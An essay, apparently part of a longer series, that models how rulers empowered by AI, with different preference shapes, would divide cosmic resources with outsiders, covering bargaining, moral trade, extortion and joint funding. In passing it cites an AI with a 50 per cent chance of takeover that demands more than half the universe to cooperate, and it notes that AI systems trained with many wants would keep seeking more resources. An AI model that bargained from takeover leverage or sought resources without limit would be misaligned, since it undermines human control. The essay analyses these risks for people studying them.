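Real people want many things at once, and the mix changes as they get richer. Someone who spends each extra dollar on what he then values most will satisfy his most urgent wants first. After that, almost all his extra money goes to whichever want fades most slowly as he spends on it.

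Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay about things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, works through an example. Each person values basic goods such as food, shelter and luxuries (x dollars' worth), simulations of himself (y), and a shared good (g) that everybody likes a little, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. The person's utility is

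u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g

When a person already spends $x on basic goods, one more dollar of them adds about 1/(2√x) to his utility, which is 0.05 at $100 and 0.025 at $400. A dollar of simulations always adds 0.025, so beyond $400 each dollar adds more utility if he spends it on simulations. A dictator with $100 trillion therefore spends $400 on basic goods and the rest on simulations of himself.

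He spends nothing on the shared good. Per dollar, he values it one five-billionth as much as the simulations, and since neither value fades, a larger fortune would not change his mind. (In the essay's version with ten billion equally rich people, coordinated giving changes the result completely.)

This dictator would spend all his money on basic goods if he had only $300, but would put 96 per cent of it into simulations if he had $10,000. His values are the same in both cases, but no one could predict from his behaviour at $300 how he would behave once he was richer.

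Forethought's numbers imply a fairly strong taste for simulations, but a much weaker one would still lead a sufficiently rich dictator to spend nearly everything on them. If the taste were a million times weaker, he would start buying simulations only once his wealth passed $400 trillion. With $100 trillion, he would buy none and would look entirely satiable. But suppose that wealth grows in proportion to energy, and that he later captures all the Sun's light instead of the small part that falls on Earth. He would then have about $2 × 10^23, and would spend all but about two billionths of it on simulations.

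Satiable behaviour today is therefore poor evidence of satiable values at cosmic scale. Nobody has ever had a budget large enough for such a faint want to affect their spending. Nor can anyone yet buy a copy of themselves or an extra thousand years of life, so even a strong want for these things would have little effect on how people spend. Yudkowsky similarly points out that the friend who seems to lack ambition has never been offered the universe. He reasons in a similar way that if training leaves an AI system with a hundred different wants, a little more energy would probably always help satisfy at least one of them.

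This reasoning shows how a hidden linear want would take over, but it gives no evidence that most people have one.

### What four kinds of ruler would leave to others

How much a ruler gives away depends on how quickly his own wants fade as they are met, compared with his concern for others. The table compares four possibilities, similar to ones that Forethought discusses. Out of 10^11 galaxies, a ruler uses x for himself and leaves g to others. k is the strength of his concern for others, set to one billionth in the last column, and a is the fraction of his budget that he always gives, set to one millionth.

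| Preferences | What the ruler maximises | Condition for giving | Left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of one galaxy | min(x, 1) + kg | He owns more than one galaxy, and k is above zero | All but one galaxy |
| Linear in own ends, small linear concern for others | x + kg | k is above 1 | Nothing |
| Logarithmic in own ends, linear concern for others | ln x + kg | He owns more than 1/k galaxies | 99 billion galaxies (99%) |
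| Fixed budget shares | x^(1 − a) × g^a | a is above zero | 100,000 galaxies |

If each of these rulers owned only one galaxy, the threshold, linear and logarithmic rulers would keep all of it and the fixed-share ruler would give away a millionth, so they would be hard to tell apart. With 10^11 galaxies, the linear ruler would still keep everything, but the threshold and logarithmic rulers would give nearly everything away.

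The linear ruler keeps everything if k is below 1 and gives everything away if it is above 1. Making k a hundred million times larger would change nothing, since it would still be only 0.1. This case defeats the argument about people who are more than zero altruistic, because the ruler does care about outsiders but always cares about something else more.

The logarithmic ruler keeps a billion galaxies and gives away every further one. The share he gives away depends on how the total number of galaxies compares with 1/k. If his concern for others were ten times weaker, he would leave 90 per cent of the galaxies. If it were a hundred times weaker, or absent, he would take them all. By contrast, the threshold ruler with no concern for others would stop at one galaxy and leave the rest for others to claim.

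Fixed budget shares are perhaps the closest match to how people behave now. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that people who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. This pattern could arise if a selfish part and an altruistic part of the same person bargained over the budget. If returns diminish in the same way for both, they settle on a split that does not change with wealth. But if the selfish part's returns are logarithmic and the altruistic part's are linear, the share for others rises as the person gets richer. So someone who gives a steady 2 per cent today might give far more as a ruler, or far less if the selfish part's returns turned out to be the linear ones.

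### Why something might still be left over

Forethought finds it somewhat plausible that expansionists are rare, because most people today seem not to care what happens in distant galaxies. But it also says people might come to want more if they think harder about what they want, run out of ordinary things to want, or gain technology that lets them personally enjoy enormous quantities of resources. Rulers with advanced AI would probably have the time and the means for all three.

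Yudkowsky accepts that some people would do nothing with the universe, though he expects fewer of them than seem unambitious now. He adds that even laziness may not keep a person's claims small, because the laziest course could be to build helpers that are not lazy. A ruler might tell his AI systems to make sure he never lacks anything, and then forget about it. That order sets no limit, and each extra galaxy would add slightly to his reserve against bad luck. The worry is smaller if the rulers are secure, but the systems would still need to be told, or to work out, that one galaxy is enough.

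People's indifference today is still some evidence. If linear selfish wants were strong and widespread, more people would probably say they wanted thousands of copies of themselves, since they lose nothing by saying so. But the argument does not depend on strong wants, and people can hardly report a preference they have never had occasion to form.

A more hopeful reply is that the slowest-fading want may be altruistic. If the dictator's formula had no simulations in it but was otherwise the same, he would spend only on basic goods until he had $10^22, a hundred million times the original $100 trillion. After that, every further dollar would go to the shared good. With the $2 × 10^23 that came with the Sun's whole output, he would give away about 95 per cent. He would give almost everything instead of nothing, even though his concern for others is as tiny as before, because no selfish want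 competes with it at that scale.

*All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an essay on how attitudes to risk follow from the shape of preferences, guesses that people really are like this. It suggests that once a person has made his own surroundings as good as they can be, his remaining preferences are mostly about things beyond his own experience.

Forethought gives two theoretical arguments for linear values. The first is that the value of doing good here should not depend on how much good there is in some remote galaxy. Given some standard technical assumptions, it follows that twice as many equally good lives are twice as valuable. The second is that even if the value of good things levels off, any one person can probably affect only a small part of all the good in the universe, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. Both arguments apply most naturally to someone who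 cares about the universe as a whole, and a person who wants palaces has no similar reason to want them without limit.

An ideologue who thinks that every extra convert matters equally, wherever the others live, can use that belief to justify filling galaxies with converts. Forethought concludes that a larger share of resources will probably go to altruistic ends than today, but that the argument is too weak to expect that most will. It also notes that billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of their estimated income, though they met their ordinary needs long ago.

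Even a small fixed share would be enormous in absolute terms. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* calculates that if AI makes the economy a hundred times larger, people with no capital need only 1 per cent of all wealth to stay as well off as they are now. If the economy grows a millionfold, they need 0.0001 per cent. In the United States, about 2 per cent of income already moves through charity and 25 per cent through government, so the target looks easy to reach. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* playfully argues that because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, the worst that could happen to a reader under an oligarchy is to own a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies.

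The quantities are larger than those in the joke. If ten rulers split 10^11 galaxies equally and only one kept a pledge to give away 10 per cent, outsiders would get a billion galaxies, or one for every eight people now alive.

But most of the redistribution in the American figures is taxation, and nobody could tax a ruler of this kind without his consent. The charitable part is large enough for everyone's comfort only if the ruler's giving keeps up with his wealth, as it does for a ruler with fixed budget shares. A linear ruler may have given to charity when he was merely rich, perhaps for the sake of his reputation, so outsiders can infer little from that about what he will do when he no longer needs one. A pledge might still bind him if he values keeping his word more than the galaxies he would have to give up. Even then, it would satisfy only the people who care about comfort, since he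 would keep the other 90 per cent of his share.

Commenters on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of informal notes on how AI might concentrate power, argued about a group of rulers that included a few altruists. One imagined that the altruists would set up reserves for ordinary people, and asked what the selfish rulers would gain by interfering. Another replied that most people might instead end up under someone less altruistic, and expected callousness and abuse of power to outweigh altruism. An easily satisfied ruler would gain nothing by interfering, but an expansionist would gain the reserve's resources, which are worth as much to him as any others. The reserve's survival would therefore depend on whether he could take them.

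## How rulers with different values would divide the resources

How the rulers divide resources among themselves determines whether an expansionist can take what another ruler sets aside for outsiders. In one hypothetical case, three rulers are equally powerful, but one is easily satisfied, one is altruistic and one is expansionist. The easily satisfied ruler needs 1 per cent of cosmic resources. He would slightly prefer outsiders to have whatever he leaves, but he would give up almost nothing of his own for that.

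Under protected shares, each ruler owns a third of the resources. The easily satisfied ruler keeps 1 per cent of the total and gives away the other 32.3 per cent, and the altruist spends their whole third on others, so outsiders get 65.7 per cent.

Under open claims, a ruler owns only what he uses, and holding galaxies for outsiders does not count as use. The altruist and the expansionist therefore split the surplus that the easily satisfied ruler would have given to outsiders, and each ends up with 49.5 per cent. Outsiders benefit only from the altruist's share.

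If the three rulers decide everything by majority vote, any two can overrule the third. The easily satisfied ruler and the altruist can then give outsiders 99 per cent, but this depends on the easily satisfied ruler's slight preference for leaving the rest to outsiders. Without that preference, he might vote with whoever first promised him his 1 per cent, and outsiders could get nothing.

Under majority rule, two expansionists could also outvote a lone altruist. Forethought warns in *Convergence and Compromise* that majorities sometimes ban things that they do not value but a minority values highly. Most rich countries, for example, criminalise MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which are arguably not very harmful. Two easygoing rulers who found digital minds distasteful could stop an altruist from creating any, without giving up anything themselves.

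If every ruler has a veto, nobody gets anything until they all agree, and the result depends on how they bargain.

### Bargaining with a veto

Economists often model such a bargain with a method that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. For each possible agreement, they work out how much each party gains compared with no agreement, then multiply the gains. The method selects the agreement with the largest product. An agreement that leaves one party with almost nothing scores badly, even if the other party gains a lot.

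Take just two rulers, one easily satisfied and one expansionist, who both get nothing if they disagree. Let x be the share of the easily satisfied ruler. His satisfaction rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from nothing to 1 per cent, and then stops rising. The expansionist values his own share, 1 − x, in direct proportion to its size. The product of their gains is

min(x/0.01, 1) × (1 − x)

An equal split gives a product of 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. If the easily satisfied ruler takes 10 per cent, the product is 0.9, and if he takes 1 per cent, it is 0.99. If he takes less than 1 per cent, the product falls steeply, to about 0.5 when he gets half of what he needs. So he takes 1 per cent, the expansionist takes 99 per cent, and outsiders get nothing.

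Both rulers have done very well. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on dividing the cosmos between everyday and more exotic values, defends a 99 to 1 split as fair because each side gets about 99 per cent of what it wants. It also expresses some unease about giving nearly all the stars to one set of values. A plainer objection in this case is that outsiders had no part in the bargain.

Outsiders still get nothing if the easily satisfied ruler has only a faint wish to help them. Suppose he values giving them all cosmic resources a tenth as much as his own complete satisfaction. Giving them the first 1 per cent raises his gain from 1 to 1.001 but cuts the expansionist's from 0.99 to 0.98, so the product of their gains falls. In this model, outsiders get something only if he values giving them all cosmic resources at least slightly more than his own complete satisfaction.

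He also needs the power to insist, and one source of it is already having what he needs. Suppose he owns his 1 per cent securely before the two of them bargain over the rest. If the talks fail, he loses only the chance to satisfy his faint wish, while the expansionist loses everything he hoped for. Let g be the share that goes to outsiders and k the strength of the wish. The product is now

kg × (0.99 − g)

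which is greatest when g is 49.5 per cent, for any k above zero. Outsiders go from nothing to almost half of everything, though the ruler cares about them no more than before. (Someone whose wish is really that faint may not bother to hold out for it, so this is probably too optimistic.)

A protected share gives him similar power. If he owned half of everything, he could keep 1 per cent and give away the other 49 without asking anyone.

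Forethought also argues that the timing of a bargain matters. People who bargain before they are rich may care mostly about goods that soon satisfy them. Once they are very rich, they have only their linear wants left to bargain over, and these are much harder to satisfy because each extra unit of resources is worth as much to them as the last. Suppose the other ruler is an altruist, and the ruler who needs 1 per cent has a faint taste for more galaxies instead of a faint wish to help. If they bargain before either owns anything, he takes 1 per cent and the altruist gets 99. If he has already secured his 1 per cent, they split the rest equally, and outsiders lose about half of what they would have had.

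A late bargain is therefore good for outsiders if the rulers' remaining wants are kind and bad if they are selfish. People who have just taken control of the world are presumably already rich, so a late bargain seems more likely.

The example also assumes that both sides get nothing if they disagree. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that each side's share in a compromise will roughly match its chance of winning a fight. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of an AI with linear values and a 50 per cent chance of taking over, which would cooperate only in return for more than half the universe. Even if the rulers never fight, an expansionist with an 80 per cent chance of winning can limit an altruist to about a fifth of the resources. The easily satisfied ruler would still get his 1 per cent, because the expansionist gives up so little by granting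 it.

The table shows the share of resources that reaches outsiders when three rulers have equal power, counting whatever an altruist holds as part of that share. Each easily satisfied ruler needs 1 per cent and would slightly prefer to give outsiders the rest. In the veto row, nobody has secured any resources before the bargain.

| Rule | One of each type | Two easily satisfied, one expansionist | One altruist, two expansionists |
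|---|---|---|---|
| Protected shares | 65.7% | 64.7% | 33.3% |
| Open claims | 49.5% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Joint decision, each with a veto | 49.5% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Joint decision by majority | up to 99% | up to 98% | 0% |

Only the protected-shares rule gives outsiders something in all three groups. Majority rule leaves them the most when most rulers are even slightly kind and the least when most are expansionist. The zero in the veto row would become 65.3 per cent if the two easily satisfied rulers had secured their own needs first.

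### Trading the Milky Way for everything else

However the rulers first divide the resources, they can improve on the division through moral trade, an exchange that both sides accept because each judges the result better by its own values. In Forethought's main example, a majority who want a common-sense utopia take the Milky Way, and a minority of total utilitarians take every other galaxy. Both groups get a future close to the best they can imagine, even if the minority is very small.

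Suppose two rulers each own half of every galaxy, and one cares only about the Milky Way. He swaps his half of the distant galaxies for the other half of the Milky Way, which doubles his share of what he values. The other ruler gives up half a galaxy and gains the equivalent of about fifty billion galaxies.

Rulers can trade over time as well as place. If a ruler values everything 1 per cent less for each year he has to wait, something that arrives in a thousand years is worth about one twenty-thousandth as much to him as the same thing today. Nobody can reach a galaxy a billion light-years away in less than a billion years, so he would sell it for practically nothing to a ruler who does not mind waiting.

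They can also trade over risk, since even a very advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose there is an even chance that aliens hold a group of three such galaxies. A ruler with linear values would value the group at one and a half galaxies and would give one safe galaxy for it. A ruler who needs only one galaxy would rather have the safe one. The risk could be large, because *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which a civilisation from Earth would get between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before meeting others, at most 0.03 per cent of the hundred billion assumed so far.

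Some trades would help minds that no ruler set out to help. If an expansionist uses digital minds as servants and does not care how they feel, making them happy might reduce his output by 1 per cent. An altruist could give him slightly more than that in return and improve the lives of everyone in the expansionist's half of the cosmos. This might be one of the most efficient ways for an altruist to do good.

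Rulers can still clash over goals that require few resources. For example, two rulers may both need the same holy city, and neither would accept a copy of it or a galaxy in exchange. Tomasik notes that offering people money for something sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they are more willing to trade one sacred thing for another.

### Why two linear views gain little from each other

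If an altruist and an expansionist both have linear values and neither minds waiting, they can gain little by trading resources that differ in location, timing or risk. Both want the distant galaxies, because each additional galaxy is worth as much to them as the last.

Two rulers could still gain from a deal if their values were resource-compatible. One might care only about bliss and the other only about wisdom, and they could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. If each ruler instead keeps half the resources, he gets 50 per cent of what he could have had with everything. If they devote all the resources to a hybrid, each gets whatever fraction of his ideal the hybrid achieves, so they gain only if that fraction is above one half, and at most they double their value. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by a hundred sets of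 values at once, and doubts that such a thing usually exists.

A more ordinary compromise might gain much less. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. Each group has an even chance of winning control of the future, so each expects 50 per cent of what it wants. They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with insects that the ecologists care least about. Tomasik guesses that each side would then get about 60 per cent of what it wants, a fifth more than it expected without a deal.

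Similar values can make a deal harder. Forethought gives the example of two people who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods. The same act of worship can't satisfy both, so each would probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other. Two rulers who each want to fill galaxies with copies of themselves have the same problem.

Some rulers might not want to divide the resources at all. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this person, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so they would rather toss a coin for everything. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. If an altruist and an expansionist both thought this way, outsiders would have an even chance of getting everything or nothing instead of a guaranteed half.

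Because people with linear values gain so little from trading with each other, it matters how much altruists control compared with others who have linear values. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear values as among people in general. If so, altruists' share would grow about tenfold once people without linear values had sold the galaxies they did not want.

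The guess rests partly on the fact that the few people who care about cosmic quantities of anything today are unusually likely to be altruistic. If reflection and wealth gave everybody linear values, nobody would trade cosmic resources to altruists for little in return, and the tenfold gain would disappear. This is another reason a late bargain is worse for altruists, since it leaves more time for values to change in this way.

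### How control drifts to linear values

A ruler with satiable values, whose wants level off, can trade distant galaxies for nearby ones, or risky ones for safe ones, with a ruler whose values are linear. Each trade leaves the satiable ruler content but gives the linear ruler a larger share of the total. Forethought expects people with satiable values to trade away most of their resources in this way.

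Protected shares do not prevent this, because the protection stops other people from taking a share but not its owner from selling it. The rulers could forbid such sales, but then altruists could not buy shares either. A ruler who sells everything he does not currently want may also regret it if he later wants a much longer life or comes to care about outsiders, because he will no longer have the galaxies he needs.

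Saving has a similar effect. Suppose two rulers start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows 5 per cent richer each year, while the other spends part of his income and grows 3 per cent richer. After a century the saver has almost seven times as much, and after five centuries about 15,000 times as much. Growth at these rates cannot continue once they have claimed every reachable galaxy. Saving also makes no difference if the rulers divide everything at the start and never revise the division, but if they can sell galaxies, most of the cosmos could change hands very quickly.

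A linear ruler will take any bet that increases his resources on average, but this is a less dependable way to gain control. Ten successive double-or-nothing bets, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, multiply the gambler's wealth about sixfold on average. But he has only a 0.6 per cent chance of winning all ten, and otherwise he loses everything. In a population of millions, a few gamblers would win enough to leave people with linear values wealthier overall, but a lone gambler among five rulers would most likely be ruined. He would gain control more reliably by spreading his bets, for example over thousands of distant galaxies that may or may not be empty.

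This holds whatever the ruler wants the resources for. A patient altruist with linear values can save, take sensible risks and buy up distant galaxies just as well as an expansionist can. Forethought suggests that altruists might save more than most people, because waiting lets them help more people. If the group contains an altruist and no expansionist, nearly everything drifts in the same way to someone who will use it for others.

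An altruist may be at a disadvantage to an expansionist. He may want to spend some of his wealth helping people who are alive now, which the expansionist would not do. If they start with equal wealth and earn the same returns, but the altruist gives away 1 per cent of his wealth each year, after a century he will have 37 per cent as much as the expansionist. He might also delay settling a galaxy until he is sure that he will not fill it with suffering, while the expansionist sends his probes at once.

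### Threats against an altruist

An altruistic ruler would be vulnerable to threats from the others. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can extract resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat many animals. Similarly, an expansionist could threaten to create billions of suffering minds unless the altruist handed over his galaxies. The threat would not work on rulers who do not care about such minds.

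*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, gives a simple case. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. This resembles an ordinary bargain because both of them would prefer the payment to the button being pressed, but here Bob would be better off if Alice had never existed.

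The more heavily an altruist weighs suffering against happiness, the more he would give up to stop someone from causing it. Suppose he and an expansionist each own half of all cosmic resources, and the expansionist threatens to use 1 per cent of the total to make minds suffer. If the altruist thinks that suffering matters as much as the happiness the same resources could produce, he will give up at most 1 per cent of the total, which is also what the expansionist would have to use to carry out the threat. If he thinks suffering matters a hundred times as much, he would rather give up his whole half than let it happen.

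Suppose an expansionist ruler threatens to create minds that suffer unless an altruistic ruler hands over some of his galaxies. If the altruist gives in, outsiders lose the galaxies he would have used for their good. Outsiders also lose if he refuses and the expansionist carries out the threat, because the minds created to suffer are outsiders too.

Suppose that this altruist always refuses and that suffering really does matter a hundred times as much. Suppose also that without him the expansionist would own everything and have no reason to make anyone suffer. Including the altruist then does more good than harm only if the expansionist is less than 50 per cent likely to carry out the threat. If suffering matters a thousand times as much, the likelihood has to be below 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but under assumptions like these an altruist's presence could make things worse even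 if threats are rarely carried out. Forethought takes the danger seriously, though it has not studied threats in depth.

The altruist could deter extortion by committing to retaliate. Suppose Bob also had a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he were certain to press it in reply, pressing her button would cost Alice $2,500 instead of $500. An altruist could also make it known that he never gives in. The other rulers might help punish extortion because any of them could be extorted next, but they have less reason to help if only the altruist has anything that a threat could target.

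Commitments can also go wrong. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, warns that AIs able to bind themselves might lock in incompatible demands. The same could happen to rulers. If the expansionist has committed to punishing any refusal and the altruist has committed to refusing, the suffering happens even though neither wants it.

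The group also proposes that the altruist adopt a "surrogate goal". He would make himself care intensely about preventing something harmless, such as the creation of a particular kind of sphere, so that extortionists threaten to make spheres instead of suffering minds. If they carry out the threat, nobody gets hurt. But, as the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges, he could still lose resources by paying. That loss would leave outsiders poorer, even though they would be safe from torment.

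Forethought doubts that law would solve the problem. Legal systems already punish extortion, but none has defined it in a way that covers every threat to destroy something of value. Forethought worries less about threats to withhold a benefit, since threatening harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources. Outsiders who depend on a ruler for food and energy are an exception, because losing these could be fatal.

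### What a gift is worth

Outsiders who live on what a ruler chooses to give them may own nothing themselves. Even if the rulers' arrangement lasts for ever, it protects the ruler's claim to his galaxies without obliging him to keep giving. If there is a 1 per cent chance each century that he loses interest, his support has a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years and practically no chance of lasting a million.

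A ruler could give outsiders galaxies outright, but they would still need someone to defend their title, since the rulers control all the force. Under protected shares, the rulers could extend the same protection to outsiders. An expansionist ruler might agree to this if he feared that breaking one title would weaken his own. Under open claims, he would not have that reason to agree.

Distance might make it harder for a ruler to take back resources given to others. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, is 110 million light-years across. Tomasik calculates that if delegates from its edges met at the centre, each round of talks would take 110 million years. He therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first self-replicating probes leave. Once outsiders' probes were far enough away, a ruler who changed his mind might be unable to catch them.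 *Stratified Utopia* adds that a galaxy may be much easier to defend than to capture.

But distance would also protect anyone who cheated. If an expansionist's probes settled the outsiders' galaxies first, nobody at home would know for millions of years, and it is unclear who could do anything about it. Tomasik suggests that all parties could jointly send out one agreed package of probes, so that none could take more than its share. Even then, he doubts that minds that keep learning and changing would hold the same goals for billions of years.

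A gift can also be safe but too small, even if it sounds as generous as the terraformed moon in Astral Codex Ten's joke. If extra energy lets people live longer, outsiders with 1 per cent of the resources may get only 1 per cent of the possible lifespan. They would then die while the rulers still had energy to spare.

If everyone now alive shared 1 per cent of the galaxies, there would be eight people to each galaxy. If those eight could store all the hydrogen in their galaxy's stars and fuse it as needed, it would last them roughly 10^45 years at 100 watts each. With all the galaxies, everyone would have about 10^47 years. People who turned down Posner's gamble would probably not feel cheated by the smaller number, but someone who values every year equally would see it as a 99 per cent loss.

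Outsiders might prefer to use their energy to have more children. A hundredth of the resources would then support a hundredth as many lives, and most of the loss would fall on people who never exist. Whether that counts as a loss depends on the dispute about person-affecting morality that also separates the two standards for leaving enough.

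## When every ruler cares a little about others

Suppose each ruler would like outsiders to flourish but cares more about his own projects. A ruler with linear values would then give nothing when deciding alone. He might still accept a deal in which all the rulers give, since he would get several galaxies' worth of flourishing for each galaxy he gave up.

The economist Milton Friedman described the same situation among ordinary taxpayers in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that poverty distressed him and that he benefited from its relief just as much when somebody else paid. People like him might be willing to give if everyone else did, but not otherwise. This makes the relief of poverty a moral public good, something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Such goods attract free-riders, who benefit while others pay.

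Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, built a theory of taxation on this idea. In their example, Mutt earns $10,000 a year and Jeff earns $3,000. If Mutt is happier when Jeff has more, a transfer from Mutt to Jeff can leave both better off. Hochman and Rodgers expected Mutt to give voluntarily when there are only two people. In a large population, each giver may wait for the others to give, so people who care about the poor choose to make giving compulsory through taxes.

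In *Moral public goods*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2020) imagines a similar case with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. A tax on all the nobles raises a thousand dollars for the peasants for each dollar he pays, which is worth ten times as much to him as keeping his dollar. He would therefore vote for the tax even though he wouldn't give a dollar on his own.

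### How much each ruler has to care

Let x be what a ruler spends on his own projects, y what all the rulers together spend on the shared good, and m how much he values a unit of the shared good compared with a unit of his own projects. In Forethought's simplest model, his utility is

u = x + m × y

If he alone moves one unit to the shared good, he loses 1 and gains m, which is a bad deal whenever m is below 1. If all n rulers move one unit each, he still loses 1 but gains n × m. Joint funding therefore pays only if

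n ≥ 1/m

Five rulers will give to a shared good only if each values it at least a fifth as much as their own projects, while for a million people the threshold is a millionth. Five rulers who value it a tenth as much as their own projects would therefore give nothing, but a million people would give everything even if each valued it only a hundred-thousandth as much.

A deal also benefits each person more when more people join it. If five rulers each value the shared good at a quarter of their own projects, a deal leaves each of them 25 per cent better off by his own values. In Forethought's example, a million people each value it at a thousandth of their own projects, and a deal leaves each of them a thousand times better off.

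Nobody knows what m would be. Forethought guesses that it lies between a millionth and 1, with each tenfold range equally likely, and doubts that people have preferences much weaker than a millionth. On this guess, joint funding has a 12 per cent chance of being worthwhile for five rulers, 17 per cent for ten, 50 per cent for a thousand and 100 per cent for a million. Going from one ruler to five would therefore capture only about an eighth of what a broad distribution of power could achieve through joint funding.

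Those odds assume that all the rulers care equally. If only three of the five care about outsiders, those three must each value the shared good at least a third as much as their own projects. Some rulers may also share another cause that they prefer. Suppose all five value outsiders' flourishing a quarter as much as their own projects, so that if they all give equally, each gets 1.25 units of value per unit given. Two of them come from the same country and value its glory 80 per cent as much as their own projects. Those two can get 1.6 per unit by funding national glory together, so they leave the larger deal. The remaining three would get only 0.75 per unit, so they go back to their own projects. People who seized power together would probably share several such causes, for example a company or an ideology.

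A handful of rulers could do better than one at providing comfort for everyone now alive. Suppose this takes one galaxy, and each of five rulers would give up at most half a galaxy to bring it about. No ruler would provide it alone, but each would gladly give a fifth of a galaxy if the others did too. They might give nothing more after that, because the first galaxy given to outsiders does far more good than the billionth, and each ruler might value a further galaxy for outsiders at much less than a fifth of a galaxy for their own projects.

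### Getting everyone to pay

A deal that would benefit every ruler can still fail, because each ruler gains most by keeping their galaxies while the others give. Suppose five linear rulers own 20 billion galaxies each and value a galaxy given to the shared good at a quarter of one used for their own projects. If they all keep their galaxies, each has 20 billion galaxies' worth of value. If they all give, each has 25 billion. But if four give and one keeps, the one who keeps has 40 billion and the others have 20 billion.

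Governments solve this problem by taxing everyone, including people who do not care about the shared good. Pasour (1981), in *Pareto optimality as a guide to income redistribution*, objected that mutual benefit cannot justify a policy that harms some of the people it affects. The rulers would also face a practical problem, because no higher authority could collect the tax from them. They could tax one another by majority vote if they had agreed to be bound by the result.

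Otherwise they need a voluntary contract, which might take effect only if everybody signs. Then nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal cancels the contract. If each person signs with 99 per cent probability, five people will all sign 95 per cent of the time, and a thousand people almost never will.

A contract that needs only 90 per cent of signatures can survive a few refusals, but people may refuse to sign in the hope that enough others will. Forethought modelled a thousand people who value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their own projects. The contract succeeded only about a third of the time, although success was worth nine dollars to each signer for every dollar they paid. With 100 million people who value the good a thousandth of 1 per cent as much as their own projects, success was worth $900 per dollar paid, but the chance of success was one in 100,000.

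Future technology might also let people free-ride by altering their own minds. A person who expected such a contract could make himself stop caring about the shared good, so that its organisers would have no reason to ask him to contribute. This would be less likely to work among five rulers, because the other four would probably notice and, in the example above, would gain nothing by going ahead without him.

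Small groups therefore find it easier to cooperate but have less to gain. Friedman thought public pressure could be enough to make people contribute in a small community, but not in a large one. Five rulers could probably agree on most deals that would benefit them all, but few such deals would exist. A million people would have far more to gain and would probably need a government to collect the money. For this reason, Forethought favours spreading power widely and keeping a government that can tax people for goods they vote for.

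### One ruler, several, and several who cooperate

The dictator who spent $400 on basic goods and the rest of his $100 trillion on simulations of himself is one of three cases that Forethought compares. In the second, the same wealth is divided equally among ten billion people with the same preferences, who decide separately. Each spends $400 of their $10,000 on basic goods and the rest on simulations, as the dictator would. Together they spend $4 trillion on basic goods, $96 trillion on simulations and nothing on the shared good.

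In the third case, the ten billion people cooperate. When each person gives a dollar, the shared good receives ten billion dollars, which adds 0.05 to each person's utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. Each person therefore stops buying simulations and cuts his spending on basic goods to $100, and the shared good receives $99 trillion in total. Five cooperating rulers with these preferences would give nothing, because a dollar from each of them would add only a billionth as much to each ruler's utility as a dollar spent on simulations.

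The comparison changes if private wants fade as people satisfy them, because one very rich person satisfies most of his own wants sooner than several less rich people do. In Christiano's kingdom, a single noble with all the nobles' income would voluntarily give 45 per cent of it to the peasants. Five nobles who shared that income and decided separately would give about 8 per cent, because each would rely partly on the others to give. The original thousand nobles would give nothing if they decided separately, but would choose a 45 per cent tax if they could set one together.

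The case for a single ruler is clearest when each ruler wants only a fixed amount. Let R be all the resources and T the amount that satisfies one ruler, who would slightly prefer outsiders to have the rest. A lone ruler leaves R − T. If n rulers decide separately, each takes T, and together they leave R − nT. If T is one galaxy out of a hundred billion, five rulers leave four galaxies fewer than one ruler would. The difference matters only if T is a sizeable part of the cosmos. If T is a tenth of all resources, one ruler leaves 90 per cent, five leave half and ten leave nothing.

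If each ruler gives a fixed share of his budget, neither the number of rulers nor cooperation between them changes the share given overall. A ruler who always gives 2 per cent will not give more because others match him, so the rulers together give 2 per cent of their combined budgets.

The table applies these models to one ruler and to five equal rulers. Where a ruler's utility grows with the square root or logarithm of the resources they keep, the table uses the level of concern for others at which a lone ruler would keep 1 per cent of all resources.

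| Each ruler's preferences | One ruler leaves | Five deciding separately leave | Five cooperating leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, others valued at a tenth | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear, others valued at a quarter | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Own wants fade like a square root | 99% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Own wants fade like a logarithm | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Own wants stop at 1% of everything, faint concern for others | 99% | 95% | 95% |
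| Fixed 2% of the budget for others | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Cooperation among five rulers greatly changes the outcome only if they have linear values and already care a good deal about outsiders. If the rulers value extra resources for themselves less as they gain more, outsiders do very well under any of the three arrangements.

### Taking distant rulers into account

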